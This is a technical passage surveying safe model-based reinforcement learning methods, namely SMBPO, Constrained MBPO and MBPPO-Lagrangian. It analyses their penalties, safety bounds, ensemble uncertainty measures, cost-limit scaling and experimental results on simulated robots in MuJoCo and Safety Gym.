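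An agent cannot easily measure $D$ or $\kappa$, so Safe MBPO sets the penalty $C$ from the gap between the highest and lowest values its critic has estimated so far. Setting $C$ very high as a precaution can slow training, as large penalties did in a small grid world with lava.

### Planning with a model that may be wrong

An agent that has to learn the dynamics cannot compute the true value of an action. For this case, Thomas and colleagues use a model that outputs a set of possible next states instead of a single one. Their term for such a model is calibrated if the set always contains the true next state. The agent then values each action by the worst outcome in the set:

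$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = \tilde r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{s' \in \hat T(s,a)} \max_{a'} \underline{Q}(s',a').$$

Here $\hat T(s,a)$ is the set of predicted next states and $\tilde r$ is the reward with the penalty included. This update is called the Bellmin operator, after the Bellman equation. Each application shrinks the difference between any two estimates by a factor of $\gamma$, so repeating it converges to the same answer from any starting point. If the model is calibrated, the minimum covers the true next state, so $\underline{Q}$ is never higher than the true value.

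Their main theorem follows from the choice of $C$, which gives every unsafe action a true value below $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. An action's worst-case value is no higher than its true value, so any action whose worst-case value is at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$ must be safe. If a state has such an action, the action with the highest worst-case value is therefore safe too.

This condition is more practical than MBPO's bound on returns because the agent can check it from its own estimates, though it cannot check whether the model is calibrated. Far from the training data, the model's set of possible next states must be large to be sure of containing the true one, and a large set will probably include a crash. Every action then has a low worst-case value, and the theorem gives no guarantee. Thomas and colleagues consider it plausible that the condition holds for states in the replay buffer, where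 SMBPO starts its rollouts.

### From the theorem to the code

The program that Thomas and colleagues tested departs from this theory in several ways, most importantly by dropping the worst case. As in MBPO, it picks one network of the ensemble at random for each simulated step, so the critic learns an average over the networks' predictions. They report that averaging worked better, probably because taking the minimum was too cautious and hindered exploration.

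The difference matters most when a minority of the networks predict danger. Suppose all five networks in an ensemble predict that a step to the left leads to a state worth 40. Four predict that a step to the right leads to a state worth 60, while the fifth predicts a fall, worth $-11$ if $C = 0.11$. An agent that uses the worst-case value steps left. An agent that averages the predictions values the step to the right at 45.8 and takes it, so the robot falls if the fifth network is correct. The averaging agent would make the same choice for any $C$ below 0.4.

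The ensemble also does not meet the theorem's definition of calibration. Thomas and colleagues suggest using the networks' mean predictions as the set, but a few points in a continuous space will almost never include the exact next state.

The program also does not know $H^*$. The theorem involves no rollouts, so in theory $H^*$ affects only the size of $C$. In practice, the user has to choose a rollout length $H$, which should ideally exceed $H^*$. The program computes $C$ from the formula using the smallest and largest rewards seen so far, and presumably $H$ in place of $H^*$. If $H$ is 10 but $H^*$ is really 40, $C$ comes out at 0.11 instead of 0.49. An agent could then still get a return of up to 26 from an action that dooms it, and would prefer that action to any safe course earning less than about 0.26 per step.

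Ten steps are also very short for some of the robots. A step on Hopper lasts 8 milliseconds, so a rollout covers 0.08 seconds, in which a freely falling body drops about 3 centimetres. A robot that has begun to topple will often still be upright when the rollout ends. As with MBPO, the critic then has to predict the fall, and it must first be trained on data that includes some falls. Some falls will happen anyway, since training begins with data from a random policy.

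The other settings are close to MBPO's. Each batch contains 10% real and 90% simulated transitions. According to the appendix, SMBPO retrains the ensemble every 250 real steps, with 2,000 gradient updates each time, but in the pseudocode it does so once per episode. Rollouts last 10 steps on every task throughout training. Like MBPO, SMBPO does not check whether the model is accurate enough for rollouts of that length. In their published code, *Safe MBPO*, Thomas, Luo and Ma let the user change the rollout length.

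### Returns and violations on four robots

The tests used four simulated robots in MuJoCo. A violation occurs when Hopper, Ant or Humanoid falls over, or when the head of a modified HalfCheetah touches the ground. Any violation ends the episode. The reward was for forward movement, minus a small penalty for large actions. Thomas and colleagues removed the alive bonuses so that the reward would not already encode safety. They also removed contact forces from what Ant and Humanoid observe because these forces are hard to model, which makes the tests easier where learned models tend to be weak.

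The researchers compared SMBPO with ordinary MBPO, the same program with $C = 0$, and with MBPO with the alive bonus restored. The other four baselines had no model. Recovery RL trains a second policy that takes over when a critic predicts danger. Lagrangian relaxation adds an adjustable penalty for risk, and SQRL adds a filter that rejects risky actions. RCPO subtracts the predicted risk from the reward. The researchers used Recovery RL to tune the safety settings that these four share, then used the same values for the other three, which may have put those three at some disadvantage.

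Each method had five runs per task, and the main result is a plot of return against cumulative violations. SMBPO reached returns similar to or better than those of the model-free methods with a fraction of their violations. Part of this reduction comes from needing fewer real steps, an advantage MBPO shares. MBPO learned about as quickly per real step but committed more violations, so the penalty seems to prevent some accidents that faster learning alone does not. It is hard to say how many, because the paper gives curves but no table of counts. SMBPO still committed violations while learning a good policy.

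Thomas and colleagues also fixed $C$ by hand at different values. Larger values led to substantially fewer violations and slower learning. In theory, the best policy is equally safe for any $C$ above the threshold, so the gradual effect probably arises before the agent finds that policy. With an averaging critic, a larger $C$ gives more weight to a single network that predicts a fall, as in the example of the step to the right.

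### As a baseline for later methods

A year later, a model-free method performed about as well as SMBPO on SMBPO's four tasks. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, Zhang and Guo (2022) train a classifier on past violations to predict whether an action will lead to another one, and subtract the predicted risk from the reward. Over three runs of a million steps per task, their method did slightly worse than SMBPO on Ant and Cheetah and better on Hopper and Humanoid. This suggests that much of SMBPO's benefit comes from predicting violations early, which an agent can do without simulating anything.

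However, the comparison favors the classifier more than it appears to. The method ends a training episode as soon as the predicted risk of the next action exceeds 90%, then restarts the robot from a safe position. This is possible in MuJoCo, but a physical robot could still fall after the program stops.

Zhang and Guo later compared SMBPO with a method that first learns from recorded demonstrations, some of which show violations. In *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (2025), they report better results than SMBPO's, though SMBPO had no such data to start from. Some newer work doesn't include SMBPO in its comparisons. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) compares its method with SafeDreamer, its closest competitor, and several model-free methods.

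*Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) provides the most informative comparison on how far to trust a model. Its method, DRPO, also builds on MBPO, and it too uses 10-step rollouts and 10% real data, but it keeps safety separate from reward. One network predicts a probability distribution for the worst future breach of the safety constraint, and a backup policy takes over whenever a cautiously high estimate from that distribution is above zero. On a cart with a pole, a quadrotor and two navigation tasks from Safety Gym, with five runs each, DRPO had fewer violations during training than SMBPO on every task. Both MBPO and SMBPO had fewer than the model-free methods.

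Yu and colleagues also varied how cautious the estimate was on one navigation task, with the backup policy switched off. More caution led to fewer violations and hardly changed the return. In contrast, Thomas and colleagues had found that worst-case predictions got in the way of learning. This is probably because SMBPO combines reward and penalty in a single value, so taking the minimum makes the agent pessimistic about everything, including how fast it can run, whereas DRPO is pessimistic only about safety.

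## Adding real data when the model is uncertain: Constrained MBPO

MBPO and SMBPO fix the share of real data in advance, at 5% and 10%, regardless of how good the model is. *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner, 2021) presents an algorithm, CMBPO, that sets this share according to the model's measured uncertainty. Unlike SMBPO, CMBPO keeps cost separate from reward and tries to hold the expected total cost under a limit.

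Model error causes more trouble when there is a cost limit. If a model underestimates every policy's cost by 10%, it still ranks them correctly by cost, but a policy with a real cost of 11 has a predicted cost of 9.9 and appears to satisfy a limit of 10.

### A bound on the change in cost

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) compares a candidate policy with the current one, using data that the current policy collected in the real environment. Zanger and colleagues extend its theory to data from a learned model. For cost, their result, Boundary 4.1, is

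$$J_C(\pi') \le J_C(\pi) + \frac{L_m(\pi')}{1-\gamma} + \frac{4\,\delta\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \epsilon = \epsilon_\pi\epsilon_m + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\left(\epsilon_\pi^2 + 2\epsilon_\pi\epsilon_m\right).$$

- $J_C(\pi)$ and $J_C(\pi')$ are the real expected costs of the current policy and the candidate.
- $L_m(\pi')$ is the change that the model predicts. It averages, over the states that $\pi$ visits in the model, how much more cost the candidate's actions lead to than the current policy's.
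- $\delta$ is the largest one-step residual, $|c + \gamma V(s') - V(s)|$, where $c$ is the cost of the step and $V$ is the expected future cost according to the model. (The paper's statement of the bound omits this $\gamma$, but its proof includes it.)
- $\epsilon_\pi$ is the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state, and $\epsilon_m$ is the largest distance between the true and the learned dynamics.

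A matching lower bound holds for reward, with a minus sign before the last term.

Every part of $\epsilon$ contains $\epsilon_\pi$, so the penalty is zero if the policy does not change, however inaccurate the model is. Janner and colleagues' bound for MBPO compares a policy's real return with its simulated one, so it depends on model error even when the policy stays the same.

Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$ and both distances are 0.05. Then $\epsilon = 0.0025 + 99 \times 0.0075 = 0.745$, and multiplying by $4/(1-\gamma) = 400$ gives a penalty of $298\,\delta$. If the model can completely fail to predict a step with a cost of 1, $\delta$ is about 1, so the real cost could exceed the predicted cost by 298, while the limit in the experiments was 10. To keep the penalty below 10 with the same model error, $\epsilon_\pi$ could be at most about 0.0025, which would make learning extremely slow. The experiments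 discounted future costs by 0.97 instead of 0.99, which lowers the penalty to about 33, still more than three times the limit.

### Separate caps instead of one penalty

Zanger and colleagues therefore drop the penalty and cap its two causes. They also replace the worst cases, which nobody can compute over all states and actions, with averages over the states the policy visits in the model. Finally, they measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and has no upper limit. The total variation distance is never more than the square root of half the KL divergence. The problem becomes

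$$\max_{\pi'} L^{\text{reward}}_m(\pi') \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) + \frac{L_m(\pi')}{1-\gamma} \le d, \quad \bar D_{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi) \le d_\pi, \quad \bar D_{KL}(P\,\|\,P_m) \le d_m,$$

where $P$ is the true dynamics, $P_m$ is the model and $d$ is the cost limit.

Using caps instead of the bound removes the guarantee. The bound forces the policy to stay further below the cost limit when the model is worse, whereas the caps allow a candidate with a predicted cost of exactly 10 as long as the other two conditions hold. The cap on policy change was 0.01, which still allows an average total variation distance of about 0.07, more than in the worked example.

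The optimiser can control how far the policy moves, but it cannot directly reduce the model error. To satisfy the third condition, CMBPO has to estimate that error and then change the data.

### Estimating the error from disagreement

CMBPO's model is an ensemble of seven networks, of which it uses five. Each predicts a bell curve for the change in state. Since the true dynamics are unknown, the algorithm uses the average KL divergence between pairs of networks as a stand-in for the model's error:

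$$D(s,a) = \frac{1}{M(M-1)} \sum_{m \ne n} D_{KL}(P_m \,\|\, P_n).$$

Here $P_m$ and $P_n$ are the predictions of two of the $M$ networks. For one variable, the divergence between two normal curves with means $\mu_m$ and $\mu_n$ and the same standard deviation $\sigma$ is $(\mu_m - \mu_n)^2 / 2\sigma^2$. In the earlier example of five networks predicting a robot's speed with a standard deviation of 0.1, $D$ is below 0.02 when the means lie between 1.00 and 1.02, and 38.5 when they are 0.4, 0.9, 1.1, 1.6 and 2.0. Dividing by the variance puts joint angles and speeds on a common scale.

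Three modelling choices affect the predicted costs. First, the networks predict rewards, but a hand-written rule computes the cost from the state and action. The badly scaled targets that ruined MBPO's reward predictions therefore cannot distort the cost directly, although a wrongly predicted state still leads to a wrong cost. Second, Zanger and colleagues replaced the usual training loss because its variance estimates can be erratic far from the data. Third, each simulated step uses the mean prediction of a randomly chosen network, without added noise. They found this more stable, but a model without noise will not predict accidents that happen only when a gust or a slip comes at the wrong moment.

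### The mixing factor

Let $\bar D$ be the average disagreement over the simulated data, and $\alpha$ the real share of the data that trains the policy. CMBPO counts real transitions as having no uncertainty and chooses $\alpha$ so that

$$(1-\alpha)\,\bar D \le d_m.$$

The smallest share that satisfies this is $\alpha = 1 - d_m/\bar D$, or zero if $\bar D$ is below the cap $d_m$. To set $d_m$, the algorithm first trains the model on a small dataset from an untrained policy and measures the disagreement $\bar D_0$. The user chooses an initial real share $\alpha_0$, which gives $d_m = (1-\alpha_0)\,\bar D_0$.

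For example, with $\alpha_0 = 0.4$ and $\bar D_0 = 1$, the cap is 0.6. If a rapid policy change triples the disagreement, the real share rises to $1 - 0.6/3 = 0.8$. If the disagreement falls to 0.6 or less, the formula allows a real share of zero. The experiments started with real shares of 40%, 30% and 20% on the three tasks, far above MBPO's 5%. Each policy update used 50,000 transitions, so a share of 40% means 20,000 real ones.

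When the model is least certain about a new policy, CMBPO collects more real data with that policy. This protects the next update from bad simulated data, but exposes the robot to any unsafe actions the policy currently takes. The cap also applies only to an average, so a large share of real data can satisfy it even when the remaining simulated data contain a badly wrong prediction near a hazard.

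CMBPO needs less real data as its model improves, whereas *On Effective Scheduling of Model-based Reinforcement Learning* recommends raising the share of real data as more is collected. The reason is that a learner with many real transitions no longer needs the model to make up for a shortage. That argument holds the model's error fixed while the real data grow, and it is weaker if the error also shrinks. The analysis also covers only reward, so it does not count the damage done while collecting the data.

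### Rollouts and starting states

CMBPO adds up the disagreement along each rollout and ends the rollout when the total reaches a second cap, $d_H$. The user sets this cap through an initial rollout length, which was 5 steps on two tasks and 7 on the third. With an initial length of 5, a rollout can run for about 10 steps if the disagreement per step later halves, but stops after about 2 if it doubles. Unlike in MBPO, each rollout has its own length, an idea that MACURA and Infoprop later develop further.

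Summed disagreement is a crude measure of error. It may overstate the error in a stable system, and in an unstable one it can stay under the cap even when the simulated robot is already far from where the real one would be.

Like MBPO, the algorithm starts its rollouts from states in the replay buffer, but it prefers states that similar policies visited, because the CPO update assumes that the states come from the current policy. It samples past trajectories with probability proportional to $e^{-\beta D_{KL}}$, where $D_{KL}$ measures how much the current policy differs from the one that produced the trajectory, and $\beta = 2$. A trajectory from a policy at a divergence of 0.1 is about six times as likely to be chosen as one at a divergence of 1.

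The paper specifies the first round of model training but gives no interval for later rounds. High disagreement raises the share of real data and shortens the rollouts, but it does not trigger retraining.

### The policy update

With the data assembled, CMBPO applies the update that Achiam and colleagues developed for CPO. Let $x$ be the change in the policy's weights, $g$ and $b$ the gradients of reward and cost, $c$ the current cost minus the limit, and $H$ the matrix that describes how fast the KL divergence grows as the weights change. The update solves

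$$\max_x\; g^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + b^\top x \le 0, \quad \tfrac{1}{2}x^\top H x \le d_\pi.$$

If the current cost is 12 and the limit is 10, the step must lower the estimated cost by at least 2. The algorithm tests the proposed step on the sampled data and shrinks it until the constraints hold on that data as well. If no step within the allowed distance can satisfy the cost constraint, the algorithm moves in the direction that reduces cost, regardless of the effect on reward.

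Solving this problem also gives a penalty weight for cost, which CPO computes from scratch at every update. CPO can therefore react without the Lagrangian method's delay, provided its estimates of cost and $b$ are accurate. CMBPO estimates $b$ partly from simulated data, so if the model misses a hazard, the update does not steer the policy away from it.

### Results on three simulated robots

The "real" environments were MuJoCo simulations. In AntSafe, a four-legged robot earns reward for running past walls that it can knock over. Each step within 1.8 units of a wall adds a cost of 1, as does toppling over. In HalfCheetahSafe, a two-legged robot runs behind a moving object, and each step within 2 units of it adds a cost of 1. AntCircle rewards the four-legged robot for running along a circle and uses a cost to discourage it from leaving a corridor.

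The model-free baselines were CPO, Lagrangian versions of TRPO and PPO, and unconstrained TRPO. Unconstrained TRPO exceeded the cost limit on every task, so meeting the limits required giving up some reward. The table gives the total cost, in thousands, that each safe method accumulated before it first produced a policy that met the limit and reached a given return.

| Task (return) | CMBPO | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
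|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntSafe (2,500) | 18 | 527 | 422 | 385 |
| HalfCheetahSafe (3,000) | 58 | 100 | 515 | 223 |
| AntCircle (2,000) | 107 | 2,395 | 1,548 | 1,576 |

CMBPO matched the model-free methods' final returns. According to the abstract, it used 10 to 20 times fewer real samples, while the body of the paper gives a wider range of "1-2 orders of magnitude". These results come from four runs of CMBPO per task and only two of each baseline.

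CMBPO incurred less cost than the baselines mostly because it took fewer real steps. Compared with the best baseline, it incurred about 21 times less cost on AntSafe and 14 times less on AntCircle, which is close to its saving in samples. On HalfCheetahSafe, it incurred only 1.7 times less cost than CPO. If it still needed 10 times fewer samples there, its cost per real step was about six times as high. The learning curves fit this explanation, since CMBPO kept to the cost limit less consistently during training than the safe baselines, though its final policies met it. Zanger and colleagues attribute the violations to poor value estimates early in training, and suspect that temporary violations may even have helped CMBPO explore and reach higher returns. It still incurred 18,000 units of cost on AntSafe, one for each step in which the robot was too close to a wall or had fallen over.

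Zanger and colleagues also replaced each adaptive part with a fixed setting, tuned for a fair comparison. With a fixed rollout schedule, rising from 3 to 15 steps or from 5 to 25, the value estimates deteriorated, sometimes permanently. The evidence for adapting the mixing factor is weaker. Fixing the share of real data at 5% on AntSafe and 3% on AntCircle did somewhat worse overall, but results on AntCircle varied so much between runs that the researchers remained sceptical of the difference. Most of the demonstrated benefit therefore comes from limiting the rollouts.

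CMBPO did poorly in preliminary tests on Safety Gym. The robots there do not observe the whole state, and many of their sensor readings change together, whereas each network in the ensemble predicts the spread of each variable separately. Zanger and colleagues consider this the method's main limitation.

### When the networks agree and are wrong

Constrained MBPO sets both the real share and the rollout length on the assumption that disagreement between the networks rises with their error, so a mistake they all share can make both settings wrong. If the initial share is 40%, the formula cuts the real share to zero once disagreement falls by 40%, even if the error has not changed.

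KL divergence can also give the wrong ranking of states by uncertainty, because it depends on the variances of the predictions as well as their means. If two networks' mean predictions in a familiar state differ by 0.01 and each has a standard deviation of 0.005, the divergence is 2. If their means in an unfamiliar state differ by 0.5 and each has a standard deviation of 0.5, the divergence is only 0.5, so the measure ranks the familiar state as more uncertain.

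Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested a measure closely related to CMBPO's. They trained ensembles on fixed datasets and compared several uncertainty measures with the true error in MuJoCo. On data from policies other than the one that supplied the training data, the KL divergence between one network and the rest combined had a rank correlation with the error of only 0.03 on HalfCheetah and 0.11 on Hopper. (A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ordering, and 0 means none.) The standard deviation of the ensemble's combined prediction, which includes both the disagreement between networks and the noise each one predicts, reached 0.82 and 0.79. Lu and colleagues did not test CMBPO's average over pairs, and CMBPO's altered training loss may give steadier variances, so the poor result may not fully apply to CMBPO.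 But an ensemble's standard deviation is just as easy to compute and is better supported by evidence.

Even the better measure, the standard deviation, could weaken when policies exploited the model. Lu and colleagues trained policies in the model without any safeguard, picked those whose returns the model overestimated most, and replayed their simulated steps in MuJoCo. Its correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.61 on HalfCheetah but stayed at 0.79 on Hopper. Policies that exploit the model tend to find errors that disagreement does not reveal.

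More recent tests point the same way. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, studied a published model of a four-legged robot and found that ensemble disagreement ranked the model's errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps, but greatly understated their size. Only 4.6% of errors at that length were within one standard deviation of the ensemble's spread, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated normal distribution. Understating errors by a constant factor would do little harm to CMBPO, because its caps are multiples of the initial disagreement and the factor cancels out, but it would not cancel if it grew during training. Singh used ten 20-second episodes from one robot and trained no policy, and the five predictors shared most of their network, unlike CMBPO's.

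*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a more severe limitation for models that predict learned features of future observations. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 for actions from a policy trained for the task and 0.027 for random actions. Disagreement therefore barely tracked error on unfamiliar actions, where a safe learner most needs it to.

Even if disagreement tracked the error perfectly, CMBPO would not be cautious, because it uses disagreement only to choose data and never to raise a policy's predicted cost. DRPO, by Yu and colleagues, does include its uncertainty in the safety estimate. *Exploring Under Constraints with Model-Based Actor-Critic and Safety Filters* notes that constrained model-based methods often break strict safety requirements while they learn, and adds a planner that can take over from the policy in the real environment.

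## Retraining the model when the policy stops improving in it: MBPPO-Lagrangian

MBPO and SMBPO retrain their models on a fixed schedule. Zanger and colleagues give no schedule for CMBPO beyond the first round. The usual loop, given in the appendix of *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024), retrains the model after a preset number of real steps, whether or not the policy has finished learning from the current one.

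MBPPO-Lagrangian, the algorithm of Jayant and Bhatnagar, instead bases retraining on the policy's progress. The agent trains in the same model while its policy improves there, and returns to the real environment when the improvement stops. The algorithm adds a learned model to PPO-Lagrangian, a model-free method that combines proximal policy optimisation (PPO) with a penalty on cost weighted by the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$.

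### One round of training

1. Run the current policy in the real environment for several episodes.
2. Train an ensemble of eight networks on the data. Each predicts a bell curve for the next state.
3. Simulate rollouts of 80 steps with the current policy, choosing a network at random for each step.
4. Adjust $\lambda$ according to the simulated cost, then update the policy and its two critics (one for reward, one for cost) several times.
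5. Compare the new policy with the previous one in the six networks that did best on held-out data. If it earns more reward in more than 66% of them, return to step 3. Otherwise, return to step 1.

The networks predict only the next state. The designer supplies the reward and cost functions, so the scaling fault that spoiled MBPO's reward predictions cannot occur.

The rollouts are 80 steps long, more than three times the longest that MBPO uses, and the algorithm doesn't stop them early when the networks disagree. In the pseudocode, they start where real episodes start rather than from states in a replay buffer, so in simulation the policy trains only on the first 80 steps of an episode. This probably matters little in a navigation task, where step 500 looks much like step 50, but it would matter in a task with distinct stages.

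### Why old real data cannot be reused

The policy's training data is 5% real and 95% simulated in the first pass through steps 3 to 5, and entirely simulated in every later pass. If a round had ten passes of equal size, 0.5% of its training data would be real.

Unlike the SAC algorithm in MBPO, PPO is on-policy, which means that it needs data from the policy it is currently training, or one very close to it. For each action in a batch, PPO estimates the advantage $A$, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average in that state. It then adjusts the policy to increase the average of

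$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the new policy's probability of taking the action divided by the probability under the policy that collected the data. The clip function holds $\rho$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. Suppose $\epsilon = 0.2$ and the old policy turned left in some state with probability 0.2, which worked out well. The objective stops growing once the new policy turns left with probability 0.24. If the policy has already moved to 0.5, this sample has no effect on it.

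The advantage also goes out of date as the policy changes. Heading towards a hazard may have been safe for an early, slow policy that always turned away in time, but a later, faster policy would hit it.

Real episodes are therefore usable in the first pass, just after the current policy has collected them, but soon become stale. CMBPO, which is also on-policy, partly avoids this problem by preferring old trajectories from policies similar to the current one. MBPPO-Lagrangian instead simulates new rollouts with the latest policy.

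Old transitions can still train the model, because the physics does not depend on which policy collected them. Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) write in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* that the most successful model-free methods estimate a gradient from their data and then discard the data, while a model-based method can train its model on everything the agent has collected.

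More recent work on robots uses the same arrangement. *Dream to Remember* (2026) uses PPO to train a module that steers a general-purpose robot policy. It reuses each batch of imagined rollouts until the KL divergence between the updated module and the one that produced the batch grows too large. *Robotic World Model* (2025) reports successful PPO training on simulated rollouts of more than 100 steps. It also warns that prediction errors compound over the long rollouts PPO needs, and that the policy can exploit these errors.

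### The performance ratio

Jayant and Bhatnagar call the test in step 5 the performance ratio:

$$PR = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\zeta(\alpha_i,\theta_t) > \zeta(\alpha_i,\theta_{t-1})\big].$$

Here $\zeta(\alpha_i,\theta_t)$ is the discounted reward that the new policy $\theta_t$ earns in network $\alpha_i$, and $\theta_{t-1}$ is the previous policy. The bracketed term is 1 if the new policy earns more and 0 otherwise. With $n = 6$, an improvement in four networks gives 66.7%, which is just enough to continue. An improvement in three gives 50%, so the agent returns to the real environment.

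The rule comes from Kurutach and colleagues, whose method, ME-TRPO, trains a policy entirely in an ensemble. They introduced it after finding that, when they trained a policy for a simulated swimming robot in a single network, its predicted performance had risen by the end of each round while its real performance had fallen. Requiring improvement in most of several networks makes this less likely, because behavior that exploits one network's mistake usually fails in the others. ME-TRPO checks the ratio against a threshold of 70% after every five updates, and allows failures for 25 updates in case the policy recovers. In the pseudocode of MBPPO-Lagrangian, the first failure ends the round.

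ME-TRPO matched model-free methods on six MuJoCo tasks with about 100 times less real data. Kurutach and colleagues also tried other ways of deciding when to stop. A fixed number of updates per round worked well if they picked the right number, but that number has to be tuned. Surprisingly, stopping when the policy's real performance stopped improving, which they could measure because their environments were simulators, did worse than the ensemble. They explain that this rule was too cautious and allowed too little exploration, so the model was poorly trained.

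The ratio is a crude test in some respects. It ignores the size of each change, so training continues if four networks predict a gain of 0.1 and the other two a loss of 10. Training can also continue by chance. If the policy had stopped improving and each network were independently as likely to predict a gain as a loss, four or more of the six would still predict a gain about 34% of the time. And if all six networks share an error that the policy has learned to exploit, the ratio is 100%. CMBPO's disagreement measure has the same weakness.

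The ratio also causes a problem specific to safety, because it measures reward and leaves out cost. If the policy gains reward by cutting across a hazard, it passes the test in every network, and only $\lambda$ discourages it from doing so. When $\lambda$ has risen and the policy is learning to keep its distance at some loss of reward, it fails the test after one pass, and the agent returns to the real environment with a policy that may be only partly corrected. Counting a policy as improved when its reward minus $\lambda$ times its cost goes up would avoid both problems, but the test would then also depend on how well the model predicts cost.

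### Turning a cost limit of 18 into 0.36

The tests used episodes of 750 steps and a cost limit of 18, with a cost of 1 for each step spent in a hazard. If the algorithm compared the cost of an 80-step rollout with the full limit, the robot would have to spend more than 18 of those 80 steps in hazards before $\lambda$ rose. Since $\lambda$ starts at 1 and has a step size of 0.05, it would drop to zero after two updates for a robot exactly at the real limit, leaving the agent unconstrained.

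The obvious repair is to shrink the limit in proportion to the rollout, and $18 \times 80/750$ is 1.9. Jayant and Bhatnagar tried this and found that the policies still broke the real limit. They therefore multiply the limit by a factor $\beta$ that the user chooses:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - \beta d)\big),$$

where $J_C$ is now the average cost of a simulated rollout. In the main experiments $\beta$ was 0.02, which gives a limit of 0.36, about five times stricter than the proportional one.

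They attribute the need for this to errors in the learned model, which make the estimated cost unreliable. That is probably a large part of it, especially since a policy trained in a model tends to drift towards places where the model underestimates cost. But there seems to be a simpler cause too. The pseudocode multiplies the cost of the $p$-th simulated step by $0.99^p$, so 80 steps count as about 55, whereas the real limit applies to an undiscounted sum. The table shows how much cost each value of $\beta$ would allow in a real episode if the model were perfect and the cost evenly spread.

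| $\beta$ | Limit on simulated cost | Real episode cost it allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 18 | 247 |
| 0.107 (80/750) | 1.92 | 26 |
| 0.073 | 1.31 | 18 |
| 0.02 | 0.36 | 5 |

By this arithmetic, the proportional limit would let the robot exceed 18 even with a perfect model. The correct factor would be 0.073, and the gap between that and 0.02 allows for everything else. With $\beta = 0.02$, the model can miss almost three quarters of the cost and the policy will still be within the limit. Part of that margin may account for where the rollouts fall in the episode, since an episode that starts clear of the hazards will probably incur less cost in its first 80 steps than in later ones.

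An alternative is to estimate the cost after step 80 with a value function, as the model-based method safe-LOOP does. Jayant and Bhatnagar decided against this because the value function is an approximation. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) scales in the opposite direction, dividing the predicted cost by the number of simulated steps, multiplying by the length of an episode and comparing the result with the full limit. A predicted cost of 2 over 80 steps would become 19 over 750. This test is mathematically equivalent to the proportional limit, so it has the same weakness when the model fails to predict a hazard. However, where its planner uses a Lagrange multiplier, the multiplier depends on the cost of real episodes, whereas in MBPPO-Lagrangian it depends only on simulated cost.

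The strict limit reduces reward. In tests of a range of $\beta$ values on the PointGoal task, the real cost fell as $\beta$ fell, and so did the reward when $\beta$ became very small. The same happened on two other tasks. One would expect this from a Lagrangian method. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark in which agents see through a camera, reports that PPO-Lagrangian stays close to its cost limits but often earns the lowest reward of the methods tested, and that tighter limits reduce its reward further.

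A value of $\beta$ such as 0.02 also has to be found by trial and error, and each candidate needs its own training run in the real environment, which brings further violations. $\beta$ then stays fixed, even though the model presumably improves as data comes in. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead adjusts the level of caution during training, using the costs of real episodes.

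### Results in Safety Gym

The "real" environment was Safety Gym. In PointGoal, a simple robot with a throttle and steering has to reach a goal without entering hazards. In CarGoal, the robot has two separately driven wheels. Jayant and Bhatnagar made both tasks harder by raising the number of hazards from 10 to 15. According to the instructions with their code, they also removed the vases, another kind of obstacle.

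MBPPO-Lagrangian also changes what the robots observe, using a state representation from earlier model-based work that is easier for a network to predict. This is probably one reason the method worked on Safety Gym, where CMBPO had done poorly. Because of this change, the results provide little evidence about how well a model can be learned from the benchmark's original sensors.

Each method had eight runs per task. MBPPO-Lagrangian reached the reward of a fully trained PPO-Lagrangian after 450,000 real steps, or 600 episodes, while PPO-Lagrangian needed about 2 million steps. MBPPO-Lagrangian's final policies met the cost limit on both tasks, which CPO's did not. Up to convergence, MBPPO-Lagrangian committed about 60% fewer violations than PPO-Lagrangian.

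MBPPO-Lagrangian used 4.4 times fewer real steps than PPO-Lagrangian but committed only 2.5 times fewer violations, so it committed about 1.8 times as many violations per step. With the paper's more cautious estimate that the method is 3 to 4 times more sample-efficient, the figure is 1.2 to 1.6. As with CMBPO, the gain in safety comes from finishing sooner. The comparison is a bit unfair to the learned model, since PPO-Lagrangian's average includes a long late stretch in which its policy was already fairly safe, but there is no sign in these numbers that the model made the agent more careful while it was learning.

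safe-LOOP, which plans eight steps ahead in its model, had a similar number of violations and earned less reward. On a third task, in which a simulated car has to drive round a circle at a set speed, the two methods performed about equally after 150,000 steps, and safe-LOOP's results varied more between runs.

Huang and colleagues later listed the method among several model-based methods that fail to get close to zero cost in a number of environments, which they attribute to inaccurate modelling of the agent's safety. This doesn't contradict the original results, because those tests aimed for a cost below 18.

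The saving in real steps costs a lot of computing. The running times for 450,000 real steps were:

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3 minutes |
| CPO | 4 minutes |
| MBPPO-Lagrangian | 6 hours |
| safe-LOOP | 51 hours |

Training the model took most of the six hours. PPO-Lagrangian converges in 14 minutes, even though it takes 2 million steps, so in a simulator there is no practical reason to learn a model. Part of the gap arises because only the model-free methods ran on eight processors at a time. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark built for speed, trains its baselines for 500 million steps, over a thousand times as many as MBPPO-Lagrangian used. PPO-Lagrangian was the only one of those baselines to satisfy every cost bound on the benchmark's two harder levels.

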